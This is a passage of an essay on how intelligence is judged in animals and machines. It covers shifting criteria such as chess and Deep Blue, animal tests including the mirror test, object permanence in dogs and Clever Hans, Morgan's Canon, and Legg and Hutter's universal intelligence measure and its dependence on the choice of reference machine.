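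After IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a chess player can bypass deep thinking, as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in May 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess.

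### Anthropofabulation and anthropodenial

Besides changing a criterion after the fact, people can rig it by exaggerating human abilities and then requiring an animal or a machine to match the exaggerated description. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), calls this anthropofabulation. It combines the mistake of exaggerating what people typically do with the mistake of defining a vague psychological word by the human level of ability.

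Buckner's main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Researchers on both sides agree that chimpanzees show some skill at this when they compete, and mostly fail when they have to cooperate. A low-ranking chimpanzee will go for food that a dominant one cannot see. Some researchers count this as a limited theory of mind. Penn and Povinelli disagree, because they think a real theory of mind can represent another's mental state and reason about its effects across very different situations. They say a chimpanzee may just be reacting to where another's head and eyes point.

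Penn and Povinelli write "ms" for an animal's internal stand-in for someone else's mental state. Buckner distinguishes standards for how reliably, and in how many settings, this stand-in must track that state to count as representing it. No human tracks others' mental states perfectly. Buckner writes ms+ for typical human reliability and ms++ for the top of the human range, and argues that the sceptics ask chimpanzees for ms++. Povinelli himself has conceded that people do not rely on this abstract ability in most of their everyday dealings with others.

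The same thing happens with memory. Some researchers say that true memory of events requires consciously replaying the past, and that animals have not shown this. But human remembering is largely reconstruction, and people sincerely report the feeling of remembering events that never took place. Buckner suggests that people are tempted to exaggerate human abilities because they tend to explain their own actions by beliefs and desires, and other people's by background and circumstance. They explain the behaviour of animals, and sometimes of machines, in the second way too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to neural networks, and argues that critics examine a machine's performance very sceptically but rarely look as hard at the human performance they compare it with.

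On theory of mind, sceptics can again appeal to the difference between competence and performance. People may have an ability they seldom use, just as someone who rarely parks a lorry can still be able to park one. Buckner does not deny that exceptional abilities are worth studying, but objects to calling them the only "genuine" form of theory of mind. A definition that fits only rare moments of human thought cleanly separates people from chimpanzees, but it also excludes most of what people do.

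The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word anthropodenial for a refusal in advance to see humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in people. It is the attitude that leads to anthropectomy, which is a mistake about a particular animal. De Waal's 1997 essay *Are We in Anthropodenial?* describes Georgia, a captive chimpanzee who would hurry to a tap when she saw visitors coming, fill her mouth with water and wait among the others with her lips closed, for minutes if necessary, until the visitors came close enough to spray. Once, when de Waal pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her, she stepped back, let some of the water fall and swallowed the rest.

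Georgia may only have learned that squirting visitors gets an amusing reaction. But it would be anthropodenial to rule out planning in her case while assuming it in a child who did the same thing. Scotto makes this point by saying that researchers apply Morgan's Canon, the rule that prefers lower mental processes in explanations, to animals but forget to apply it to people.

Using either word means making a claim about what goes on in researchers' minds, which is a weakness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the case against Morgan's Canon likewise rests on claims about what comparative psychologists believe and do. Individual researchers' biases also need not make the whole field biased. Dewey's *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that the study of animal minds does best when researchers with opposite biases compete, so that each can follow their own hunch.

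### When changing a criterion is reasonable

A criterion can be good even if it comes from a bad motive. Descartes wanted to protect the immortal soul, but he still picked out two abilities, open-ended speech and general competence, that AI researchers spent decades failing to build. To show that a criterion is wrong, a critic must show that it includes things that lack intelligence or excludes things that have it.

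There is also a good reason to change a criterion when something unexpected meets it. A task like chess is a stand-in. Nobody thinks that intelligence *is* chess, but for a long time everyone who played it well was also clever in other ways. How much a pass reveals depends on this ratio:

P(passes the task, given the ability) / P(passes the task, given no such ability)

Before computers, the chance of playing good chess without a good mind was close to zero, so a good game was strong evidence of a good mind. Deep Blue showed that this chance can be large for computers, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and a win is very weak evidence. For people the chance is still as small as ever, which is why Hofstadter could go on admiring Kasparov.

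This defence requires separate evidence that the successful animal or machine lacks the ability, but people often don't give any. "It is only a machine" is not such evidence, because it assumes that machines lack the ability. The evidence was good for Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess. It is much weaker for an LLM that writes a good legal argument and can also translate, program and explain a joke. Anyone who wants to discount the LLM's success needs to show how it succeeded without the ability.

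Researchers have met the condition with animals at least once. In 1981 a team reported that a chimpanzee called Sarah could complete analogies made of shapes. For instance, if a large blue triangle was paired with a small one, a large yellow crescent had to be paired with a small yellow crescent. Twenty years later David Oden and colleagues varied the shapes more carefully and found that Sarah counted how many features changed within each pair and ignored which features they were. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two changes. Her method was clever, but it is a good reason to stop treating her success on the original puzzles as proof that she reasoned by analogy as humans do.

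### The case for a real gap

Penn and colleagues base their argument on cases like Sarah's. They accept that human minds evolved by ordinary steps, but reject Darwin's view that the human mind differs from an animal's only in degree. They say that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as two things looking alike, but that only people reason systematically about relations between relations, where the role each thing plays matters more than how it looks. Even a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think this capacity is necessary, though not sufficient, for human language, logic, causal reasoning and theory of mind.

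Take the same-different task, in which an animal gives one response if the items on a screen match and another if they do not. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all passed it, which seems to show that they have an idea of sameness. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied the display looks. Entropy is a standard measure of variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the display that each kind of icon takes up. Identical icons score 0 however many there are. Sixteen different icons score 4, but two different icons score only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. So an animal that relies on variety should do well with sixteen icons and badly with two, and only when the icons differ.

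Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people to match displays by whether the icons in them were all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the sample display from sixteen icons to two, the people did as well as before. The baboons kept their score on the "same" trials but fell to chance on the "different" trials. Most people treat any variety as "different", whereas animals respond to how much variety there is. In another study, baboons that had already mastered one kind of sameness needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn another kind, whether two objects were both food or both not food.

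The other well-known evidence comes from the trap tube, a clear tube with food inside and a hole in the middle that the food falls into if the animal pushes it the wrong way. After about 90 attempts, one of four capuchin monkeys had learned to push the food away from the hole. The experimenters then turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and harmless, but the monkey kept avoiding it. Three of seven adult chimpanzees learned the ordinary version, and none of the seven treated the harmless hole differently from the working trap. Seven of eight rooks, birds of the crow family, learned a version with two traps, but only one of those seven succeeded when the experimenters removed the visual cues that had been associated with success. Penn and colleagues conclude that animals learn what to do about a visible hole without understanding why things fall.

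Penn and colleagues say they have evidence of absence, not merely an absence of evidence. That is reasonable for the baboons, whose failures follow a pattern that the simpler explanation predicts. The trap-tube evidence is less convincing. They point out that three-year-old children solve the ordinary version within a few attempts, but give no figure for people faced with the harmless hole. Francisco Silva and colleagues tested adults on this in 2005 and found that they tended to avoid the hole too, though they presumably knew about gravity. Avoiding a hole takes no extra effort, so it reveals little about what anyone understands.

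The journal printed many commentaries alongside the paper, and they take different positions. Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming dispute the explanation that animals can match pairs just by comparing variety. Rhesus monkeys learned to tell same from different with six items and kept performing well when the number dropped to two. Yet over thousands of trials they never learned to match one pair to another by whether its items were the same. If comparing variety were enough, these monkeys should have learned to do this. Chimpanzees can do it, so Thompson and Flemming would put the important break between monkeys and chimpanzees rather than between chimpanzees and people.

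Other commentators doubt that there is one missing capacity. One commentary argues that theory of mind is about finding hidden causes of behaviour, which has little to do with relations among relations. It adds that honeybees already combine distances and landmarks in a rule-like way. José Luis Bermúdez and Derek Bickerton accept the gap, but complain that "relational reinterpretation" only gives it a new name. Louise Barrett suggests that the difference may lie outside the head, because people build diagrams and other external structures to think with.

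*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) offers an explanation that would weaken both the charge and the thesis. Our closest relatives among the hominids have all died out, and if they had survived, the difference between humans and other animals might look gradual. On this account, today's gap is real but depends on which species happened to survive. Penn and colleagues partly agree, writing in a note to their paper that all differences in biology are ultimately matters of degree. In their reply to the commentaries, they even concluded that their hypothesis is closer to Darwin's views than to those of many present-day researchers.

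Edward Wasserman, who ran many of the pigeon experiments, raises a worry about upbringing. A newly hatched pigeon and a newborn baby both move clumsily, cannot speak and show no sign of higher reasoning. Nobody yet knows which experiences turn the baby into a reasoner, or what a pigeon could do with equivalent experiences. This limits Penn and colleagues' claim to the animals tested so far, with the training they have had, but does not refute it. The same limit applies to the ape-language studies, where the apes grew up among people.

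None of this looks much like defending human status for its own sake. The thesis could be wrong, and its claim of a single cause may well be, but it rests on experiments that could have contradicted it.

### Two checks

Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to examine the new criterion itself, for example by checking whether ordinary people would meet it. Buckner takes this check from David Hume, who complained in 1739 that philosophers explain the mind by a subtlety of thought beyond both animals and "children and the common people in our own species". Ordinary people easily pass Descartes's speech test, but hardly any could compose a great concerto, so requiring that of a machine before calling it intelligent fails the check. Turing seems to have had this in mind. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent replies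 that it never could write poetry.

The result of the check depends on the age of the people used as the standard. Animals share almost any ability with six-month-olds, but hardly any animal shares the interesting abilities of twenty-year-olds. Buckner suggests using ages before children have had schooling and experience that nobody could reproduce for an animal. The result also depends on the wording of the criterion. Most adults pass if theory of mind means being *able* to reason about another person's beliefs in an unfamiliar setting, but by Povinelli's own account most fail if it means that this reasoning guides their ordinary social life.

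The other check is whether anyone stated the criterion before the result was known. People can still revise a criterion after a surprising result, but they then have to apply the revised version to the next case, without adding conditions if the animal or machine meets it. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was honest by this standard if he then said what would count as intelligence and kept to it.

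Penn and colleagues have a good defence against the charge of being self-serving, because they set out their standard in advance. In 2008 they wrote that matching one pair to another by sameness could not demonstrate analogy, even in principle. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues, Wasserman among them, reported that hooded crows had done such matching without specific training in it. Penn and colleagues can consistently say that this is not enough. They also described results that would impress them. Crows that have learned a ranked series of coloured cards should be able to place a completely new card correctly at the first attempt. A chimpanzee that sees a toy can of soda hidden in a scale model of a room should find the real one even when the experimenters move the hiding places before every trial. Someone who raised a new objection only after a chimpanzee had done that would find the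 charge harder to deny.

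## What goes wrong when animals are tested against human abilities?

Even a fair criterion has to be turned into a test, and many of the tests that psychologists give to animals began as tests for children. An animal that has the ability being tested may fail because the task also demands something else, as the pencil task did for the Zambian children, or an animal that lacks the ability may pass in a way the tester didn't anticipate. Both have happened, and researchers still disagree about which one explains some of the best-known cases.

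### Dogs and hidden treats

Object permanence is the understanding that a thing goes on existing when nobody can see it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described how babies acquire it in six stages. At stage 4, a baby finds a toy that someone has openly hidden. At stage 6, the child finds a toy that someone moved while it was hidden. Children reach this stage between 18 and 24 months, according to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*. Researchers have since given the same tasks to apes, crows, cats and dogs.

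In the stage 6 task, called invisible displacement, the experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there without the dog seeing, and then shows the dog the empty container. A dog that works out what happened should look behind the screen.

In the early 1990s Gagnon and Doré reported that dogs could find an object after it was moved out of sight inside a container. Later experimenters found that the dogs were mostly searching next to wherever the container had ended up, so the early successes seemed to result from the layout. With better controls the dogs did badly. Fiset and Plourde (2013), in *Object permanence in domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) and gray wolves*, found that both dogs and wolves could locate objects they had watched being hidden, but failed when the object was moved out of sight.

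In 2014 Corsin Müller and colleagues used a container in the easy version of the task, where the dogs could see where the reward went. The dogs searched less accurately than they did without a container, and only 2 of the 42 that started passed the control trials, in which the experimenter pretended to hide the reward. So a dog can fail the stage 6 task for a reason unrelated to unseen moves. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses this case as its example of a test that failed to reveal an ability, because the dogs were following the container instead of the treat.

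Dogs do much better on some versions with no such container. In one, the experimenter hid a treat in one of two identical boxes at the ends of a beam, then turned the beam while the dog watched. Dogs chose the right box 82% of the time after a quarter turn but 34% after a half turn, which is worse than guessing, presumably because each box then stood where the other had been. They scored 81% when the beam stayed still and their owners walked them half a circle around it. Dogs that could not see the quarter turn scored 53%, about chance, so they were not finding the treat by smell.

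The dog may have produced these results by learning that the bowl means food and that the box now holds the bowl, and then watching the box. That would take good tracking but no inference about anything unseen. *People permanence*, a study of 75 pet dogs, is harder to explain this way. A person hid behind one of two screens, the screens moved together, and the dog then saw that the person was no longer behind the original one. To find the person, the dog had to infer a switch it never saw. The dogs found their owners, and controls ruled out smell and sound, but only some dogs found a stranger. Dogs may keep a richer mental picture of people they are attached to, or they may just care less where strangers go. Cats show a similar pattern. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* reports that most studies find that cats fail the standard task but pass versions closer to their ordinary lives.

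Researchers can also drop the search and measure how long a dog looks. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, report that dogs look longer when a screen seems to pass through a solid object, or when an object changes colour or size behind a screen. Longer looking is weaker evidence than a correct search, because an odd sight may hold a dog's attention even if the dog has no belief about hidden objects. But human babies search successfully only at about 8 to 12 months, while looking times suggest that they are sensitive to hidden objects much earlier, so the hiding task underestimates some of the children it was designed for.

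### The mirror test

Gordon Gallup's mirror test, published in 1970, is the standard test of whether an animal recognises itself. Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later they used it to groom parts of themselves they could not otherwise see. He then anaesthetised them and dabbed dye above one eyebrow and on an ear. When they woke, they mostly ignored the marks until he returned the mirror, and then touched them repeatedly. Chimpanzees without mirror experience did not react this way, and neither did monkeys.

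To pass the mirror test, an animal has to be able to see the mark, be willing to look at its reflection, care about a spot on its skin, and respond in a way that a person would notice. Gorillas often don't meet the second requirement, because they usually avoid staring at each other's faces. They failed in many studies, but Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* reports that even in species with successes, such as elephants and magpies, only about 30–40% of individuals pass, and calls it irrational to conclude that the rest lack self-awareness.

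That pass rate matters a lot for small studies. Suppose every member of a species can recognise itself but each has only a 35% chance of showing it. The chance that all n animals in a study fail is then

P(all fail) = 0.65ⁿ

which is 27% for three animals and about 1% for ten. Three failures out of three therefore say very little about a species.

The opposite worry became serious in 2019, when Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that a reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, had passed the mirror test. The wrasse eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, so it can see small spots and has a reason to care about them. The team put a brown mark on each fish's throat. Quanta Magazine's *A Self-Aware Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018) describes one fish tilting its body at the mirror to show the mark, diving to scrape its throat on the sand, and returning to the mirror. The scraping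 was not an automatic reaction to anything resembling a parasite, because wrasses normally bite parasites, and Max Planck Society's *Are fish aware of themselves?* reports that unmarked fish did not scrape themselves when they saw a marked fish through a clear divider.

Gallup, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Fish Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, suggested instead that the wrasse thinks it sees another fish with a parasite and scrapes its own throat to draw that fish's attention to it. This rival explanation can be tested. In a 2022 follow-up, *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, all 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, but they still did not scrape when they saw a real marked fish. They also did not respond to blue or green marks, which do not look like parasites. A researcher who had used Gallup's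 bright dye would probably have concluded that wrasse fail the mirror test.

The researchers concede that each of these experiments, taken alone, probably has another explanation. They then tested the fish with photographs. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) found that fish new to mirrors attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers alike. After passing the mirror test, the fish attacked their own face less, even when it was pasted onto a stranger's body, but still attacked a stranger's face on their own body. Familiarity could explain why they attacked their own face less, but not why most of them also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark.

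Wrasse may have a self-concept, or an animal may be able to pass the mirror test without one. A later paper from this line of work, *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, proposes that self-awareness is at least as old as the bony fishes, around 450 million years, and probably widespread among vertebrates. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one species and nine fish. Alex Jordan, who worked on the 2019 study, was more cautious. In Sierra Club's *“Self-Aware” Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition*, he said that the result does not make a wrasse as intelligent as a chimpanzee, but that this test cannot tell the two apart. His position seems better supported, but anyone who decides that a mirror pass is weak evidence in fish needs an extra reason to treat it as strong evidence in apes.

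Dogs, like many other animals, fail the mirror test, which is not surprising because they get so much of their information by smell. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz tried a version based on smell. She let dogs sniff canisters containing various odours, including their own urine, either unaltered or with another scent added. They spent longer on their own odour when it had been altered, and longer on the altered odour than on the added scent alone, so novelty does not fully explain their interest. Gallup and James Anderson objected that this falls short of self-recognition, and they have a point, because a dog could notice that a familiar smell has changed without recognising the smell as its own. Horowitz's test does not depend on eyesight, but it has no equivalent of an animal touching the mark on its own body.

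### Different childhoods, different cages

Comparing apes with children adds a problem that redesigning the task cannot remove. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019) that researchers have compared Western children raised at home with apes raised in institutions, then attributed the difference in scores to species. Unlike many of the apes, the children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things, name them and play hiding games. A gap in scores could come from species, upbringing, the testing procedure or any mixture of these, and a design with only two groups cannot separate them.

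Some of the procedural differences are ordinary. In the object-choice task, the experimenter hides food under one of two cups and points to the right one. Dogs usually do this in an open room, while apes do it through the bars of a cage, for the experimenter's safety. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs inside a child's playpen. In one study, the barrier made no difference to how well the dogs used the pointing, though they more often made no choice. In the other, the dogs behind the barrier did no better than chance. These results are mixed, but they cast doubt on any ranking of dogs above apes that doesn't account for the barrier.

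Testing wild apes instead may not solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, captive great apes develop skills that their wild relatives don't show, including pointing and sign language. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who have run many of the ape-child comparisons, defend laboratory work by arguing that researchers can find questions through fieldwork but need experiments to show what skill lies behind a behaviour. Both points are compatible with Leavens and colleagues' complaint, and the first in a way supports it, because if living with people can teach an ape to point, an ape's score depends partly on who raised it.

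### Clever Hans

The most famous mistake in the field was to overestimate an animal. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof and seemed to read and know the calendar. In 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director looked for trickery and found none. Von Osten was sincere, and Hans could answer other people when von Osten was away.

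Oskar Pfungst, a student of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then ran tests that the commission had not, in which the questioner sometimes did not know the answer. In one, von Osten whispered a number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both of the numbers he was to add. With number cards, Hans was right more than nine times in ten when the questioner could see the card and less than one time in ten when the questioner could not. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinkers, and the horse failed whenever he could not see the questioner.

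Hans was responding to tiny movements that people didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads moved up, often by a millimetre or so, and he stopped. Pfungst could start Hans tapping just by leaning forward, without asking anything. He then played the horse's role himself, tapping while visitors to his laboratory thought of numbers, and could tell the number from the movements of nearly all of the 25 people he tested.

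When a child gives the right answer to a sum, the teacher usually assumes that the child worked it out, and is usually right. Von Osten made the same assumption about his horse, Hans. Judging Hans by a human test led onlookers to credit him with arithmetic he could not do and to miss his skill at reading human bodies. Experimenters now routinely try to prevent animals from picking up such cues. In the beam experiments, the dogs' owners faced away from the boxes when they could, and otherwise looked at a point on the wall.

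### Morgan's Canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against this sort of mistake in 1894, in reaction to a literature full of anecdotes about clever pets. His Canon favours explaining behaviour by lower mental processes rather than higher ones. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony first lifted it by accident, while looking out between the railings, and took weeks of fumbling to get quick at it. A visitor who saw only the finished skill might well have credited him with understanding latches.

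People often read Morgan's Canon as a preference for simple explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich have shown that Morgan explicitly rejected simplicity as a reason for choosing between explanations. He argued that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer in nature, and that a researcher should take this into account before crediting an animal with one.

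The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the rule is unnecessary because evidence can protect researchers from crediting animals with too much, and also from crediting them with too little. The case of Hans supports this. Pfungst chose cue-reading over arithmetic because he tested a case where the two explanations predicted different results, not because cue-reading was lower on a scale. Sober also thinks that simplicity supports a hypothesis only against the background of a particular problem, so it can't serve as a general rule for every animal. Other critics say the meaning of "higher" is unclear, since it has meant conscious thought in one dispute and anything beyond learned association in another.

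One defence of the Canon is that the evidence often doesn't settle which explanation is right, because an inventive sceptic can usually think up a chain of learned associations to fit any result after the fact. In such cases Sober's advice amounts to withholding judgement, while a researcher following the Canon should prefer the association. One argument for that preference is that associative learning is found almost everywhere in the animal kingdom, so it is the more likely explanation. But Irina Mikhalevich has pointed out that if researchers count every ambiguous case as association, it will look widespread partly because of how they counted.

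Alex Taylor and colleagues suggest that researchers study an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as whether it succeeds, since two mechanisms that produce the same successes will often fail differently. The chimpanzee Sarah's mistakes, unlike her correct answers, showed that she was counting changes.

Research on animal abilities sometimes has practical stakes. In December 2013 lawyers asked a New York court to make the owner of Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a shed, justify his captivity. They relied partly on research into what chimpanzees can understand, and the courts turned them down. Jonathan Birch argues that where a finding will feed into animal welfare policy, scientists should accept that a species has some mental state when doing so has the better expected consequences for welfare. A researcher who follows Birch may reasonably lean the opposite way from Morgan. But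 Birch's rule is a policy for acting under uncertainty, and following it doesn't make the animal more likely to have the ability.

### When the animal wins

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a test in which five numerals appeared at scattered positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The task was to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. With 650 milliseconds to look, Ayumu and a group of university students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students dropped to about 40% and Ayumu stayed near 80%. The researchers compared his memory to the near-photographic recall of some children.

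Ayumu beat the students at a test of working memory, a staple of human intelligence tests, but he had practised for years and they had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and with enough practice they matched Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result the next year. The evidence therefore supports the claim that at least one chimpanzee can do the task as well as a well-practised human, but not that he can do it better. The students' original scores had underestimated human ability, just as container tests underestimated dogs.

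Critics were right to ask for equal practice, but they asked quickly once a chimpanzee had won. A decade later, Leavens and colleagues were still pressing for matched backgrounds in comparisons that apes had lost.

People also respond differently on other tasks when researchers test them the way they test animals. In classic surveys, most people say they would take a sure $100 over a 50% chance of $200, but would gamble on a 50% chance of losing $200 rather than lose $100 for certain. Pigeons that had learned the odds by pecking did the reverse, gambling on gains and playing safe on losses. Hoeschele, Wagner and Mann (2022), in *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans*, describe how Elliot Ludvig and colleagues had people learn the odds from experience, as the pigeons had, and found that they chose like the pigeons. The apparent difference between species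 came from having people read about the gambles instead of learning the odds from experience.

### Where the list of abilities came from

Better controls or a better-designed test helped in all the cases so far. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think there is a more basic problem, because the list of abilities that researchers look for is borrowed from people. Planning, causal inference, working memory and executive control (holding back one response in favour of another) are central to the computational theory of mind, which began in the mid-twentieth century as an attempt to model human thought on computers. Comparative psychologists adopted this framework because it let them talk about what goes on inside an animal, which behaviourism had seemed to forbid. Barton and Barrett say that in adopting it, the psychologists forgot that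 the list came from work on human thought.

The framework also assumed that the senses supply input, the body carries out orders and thinking happens in between. On that view, researchers need to control for an animal's eyes, hands or tentacles to measure its thinking. Barton and Barrett deny that anyone can separate thinking from sensing and acting in this way. A macaque's primary visual area, where visual information first reaches the cortex, is 51% of the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% of the human size. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is unclear whether they are for seeing or for thinking.

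Their behavioural examples are more persuasive than the anatomy. A baby who keeps reaching for a toy in its old hiding place may reach correctly if someone puts weights on the baby's arms at a certain point in the test, or stands the baby up, which is strange if the test measures a stored idea of the object. In another experiment, Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed a coin-trick move with food in front of three species of monkey. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys were mostly fooled, but marmosets, whose thumbs do not work against their fingers as a magician's do, mostly were not. A monkey's ability to predict a hand's movements seems to depend on what its own hands can do.

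Barton and Barrett also mock the habit of calling crows "feathered apes", pointing out that nobody asks whether apes are wingless crows. They argue that an interest in human uniqueness doesn't justify such comparisons, because whatever makes people unusual is unlikely to be what separates one bird or butterfly from another. They advise studying how each animal senses, moves and learns in its own surroundings, instead of looking for the same abilities, such as planning, in every species.

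Abandoning human concepts would throw out a good deal of useful research. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson borrowed the idea of remembering past events from human psychology and asked whether scrub jays, which hide food in many places, could remember what they had hidden, where and when. The jays could, to the extent that they stopped looking for worms once enough time had passed for the worms to go off. Barton and Barrett reply that such results are consistent with human-like memory but can't rule out other mechanisms, which is why cautious researchers call it "episodic-*like*" memory. That is a fair point about the label, but the finding about the jays stands, and it came from using a human concept.

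Concepts borrowed from the study of humans are less helpful for animals that are organised very differently from us. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which taste what they touch, and a severed arm keeps exploring for a while. Reviewers of octopus intelligence have nonetheless asked whether octopuses have a theory of mind, whereas Barton and Barrett would prefer them to start with the arms.

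## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Barton and Barrett object to a list of abilities that researchers borrowed from people. One way to avoid this problem is to define intelligence without listing specific abilities. Legg and Hutter, for example, informally define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this definition into a formula that applies to anything that can act. They allow that other systems may succeed through capacities that humans don't have.

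### How universal intelligence works

The agent is the thing under test, which could be a program, an animal or a person. The environment is everything it deals with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

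Legg and Hutter use reward to convey the goal to the agent, as animal trainers do. Testers can explain a goal to a person in words, but this works poorly with a dog, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that the agent understands language. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter also cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so that even an endless game has a finite score.

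The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight than complex ones. They measure complexity by K, the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits have a high K because any program that prints them has to contain more or less all of them. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives

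Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and Σ means adding up over all the environments. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58, and the only reason to prefer 10 is that its rule is simpler.

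Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the same button always gives a reward, and K is 2. In the second, the button that gives the reward changes in a fixed cycle, and K is 5. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) Agent A repeats whatever worked last time. Agent B looks for patterns, which wastes time in the first environment.

| | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
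|---|---|---|---|
| Same button always pays (K = 2) | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Paying button follows a cycle (K = 5) | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.231, and B scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.156. A therefore ranks as more intelligent, even though B collects more reward in total. This is because the simple environment counts eight times as much as the other one.

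Legg and Hutter also estimated how some real and imaginary agents would rank. Deep Blue would score very low, since it earns reward only at chess, which carries little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation would score higher. At the top is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. It considers every possible environment, weights them as the formula does, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. A person would master the simplest environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling what human senses supply.

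### Which computer?

K is the length of the shortest program on a particular reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A different reference machine could have a built-in instruction for cycles, so that the cycling environment has K = 2 and the other has K = 5. A then scores 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.078 and B scores 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.266, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

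For many purposes the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. A few hundred bits make little difference to a string with a K of a trillion, but they greatly change a weight that halves with every bit. In the example, a shift of only three bits was enough to matter.

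Legg and Hutter admitted that they had "not entirely removed the problem", but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be. They built a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If that environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99. By a related construction, an agent that does nothing can score as close as you like to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

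Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory account of "natural" that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation does not converge. Requiring the translators to be short still leaves a choice of machine, because their length has to be measured on one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which covers the theory of prediction that supplies the formula's weights, describes the choice of machine as still widely seen as one of the theory's main challenges.

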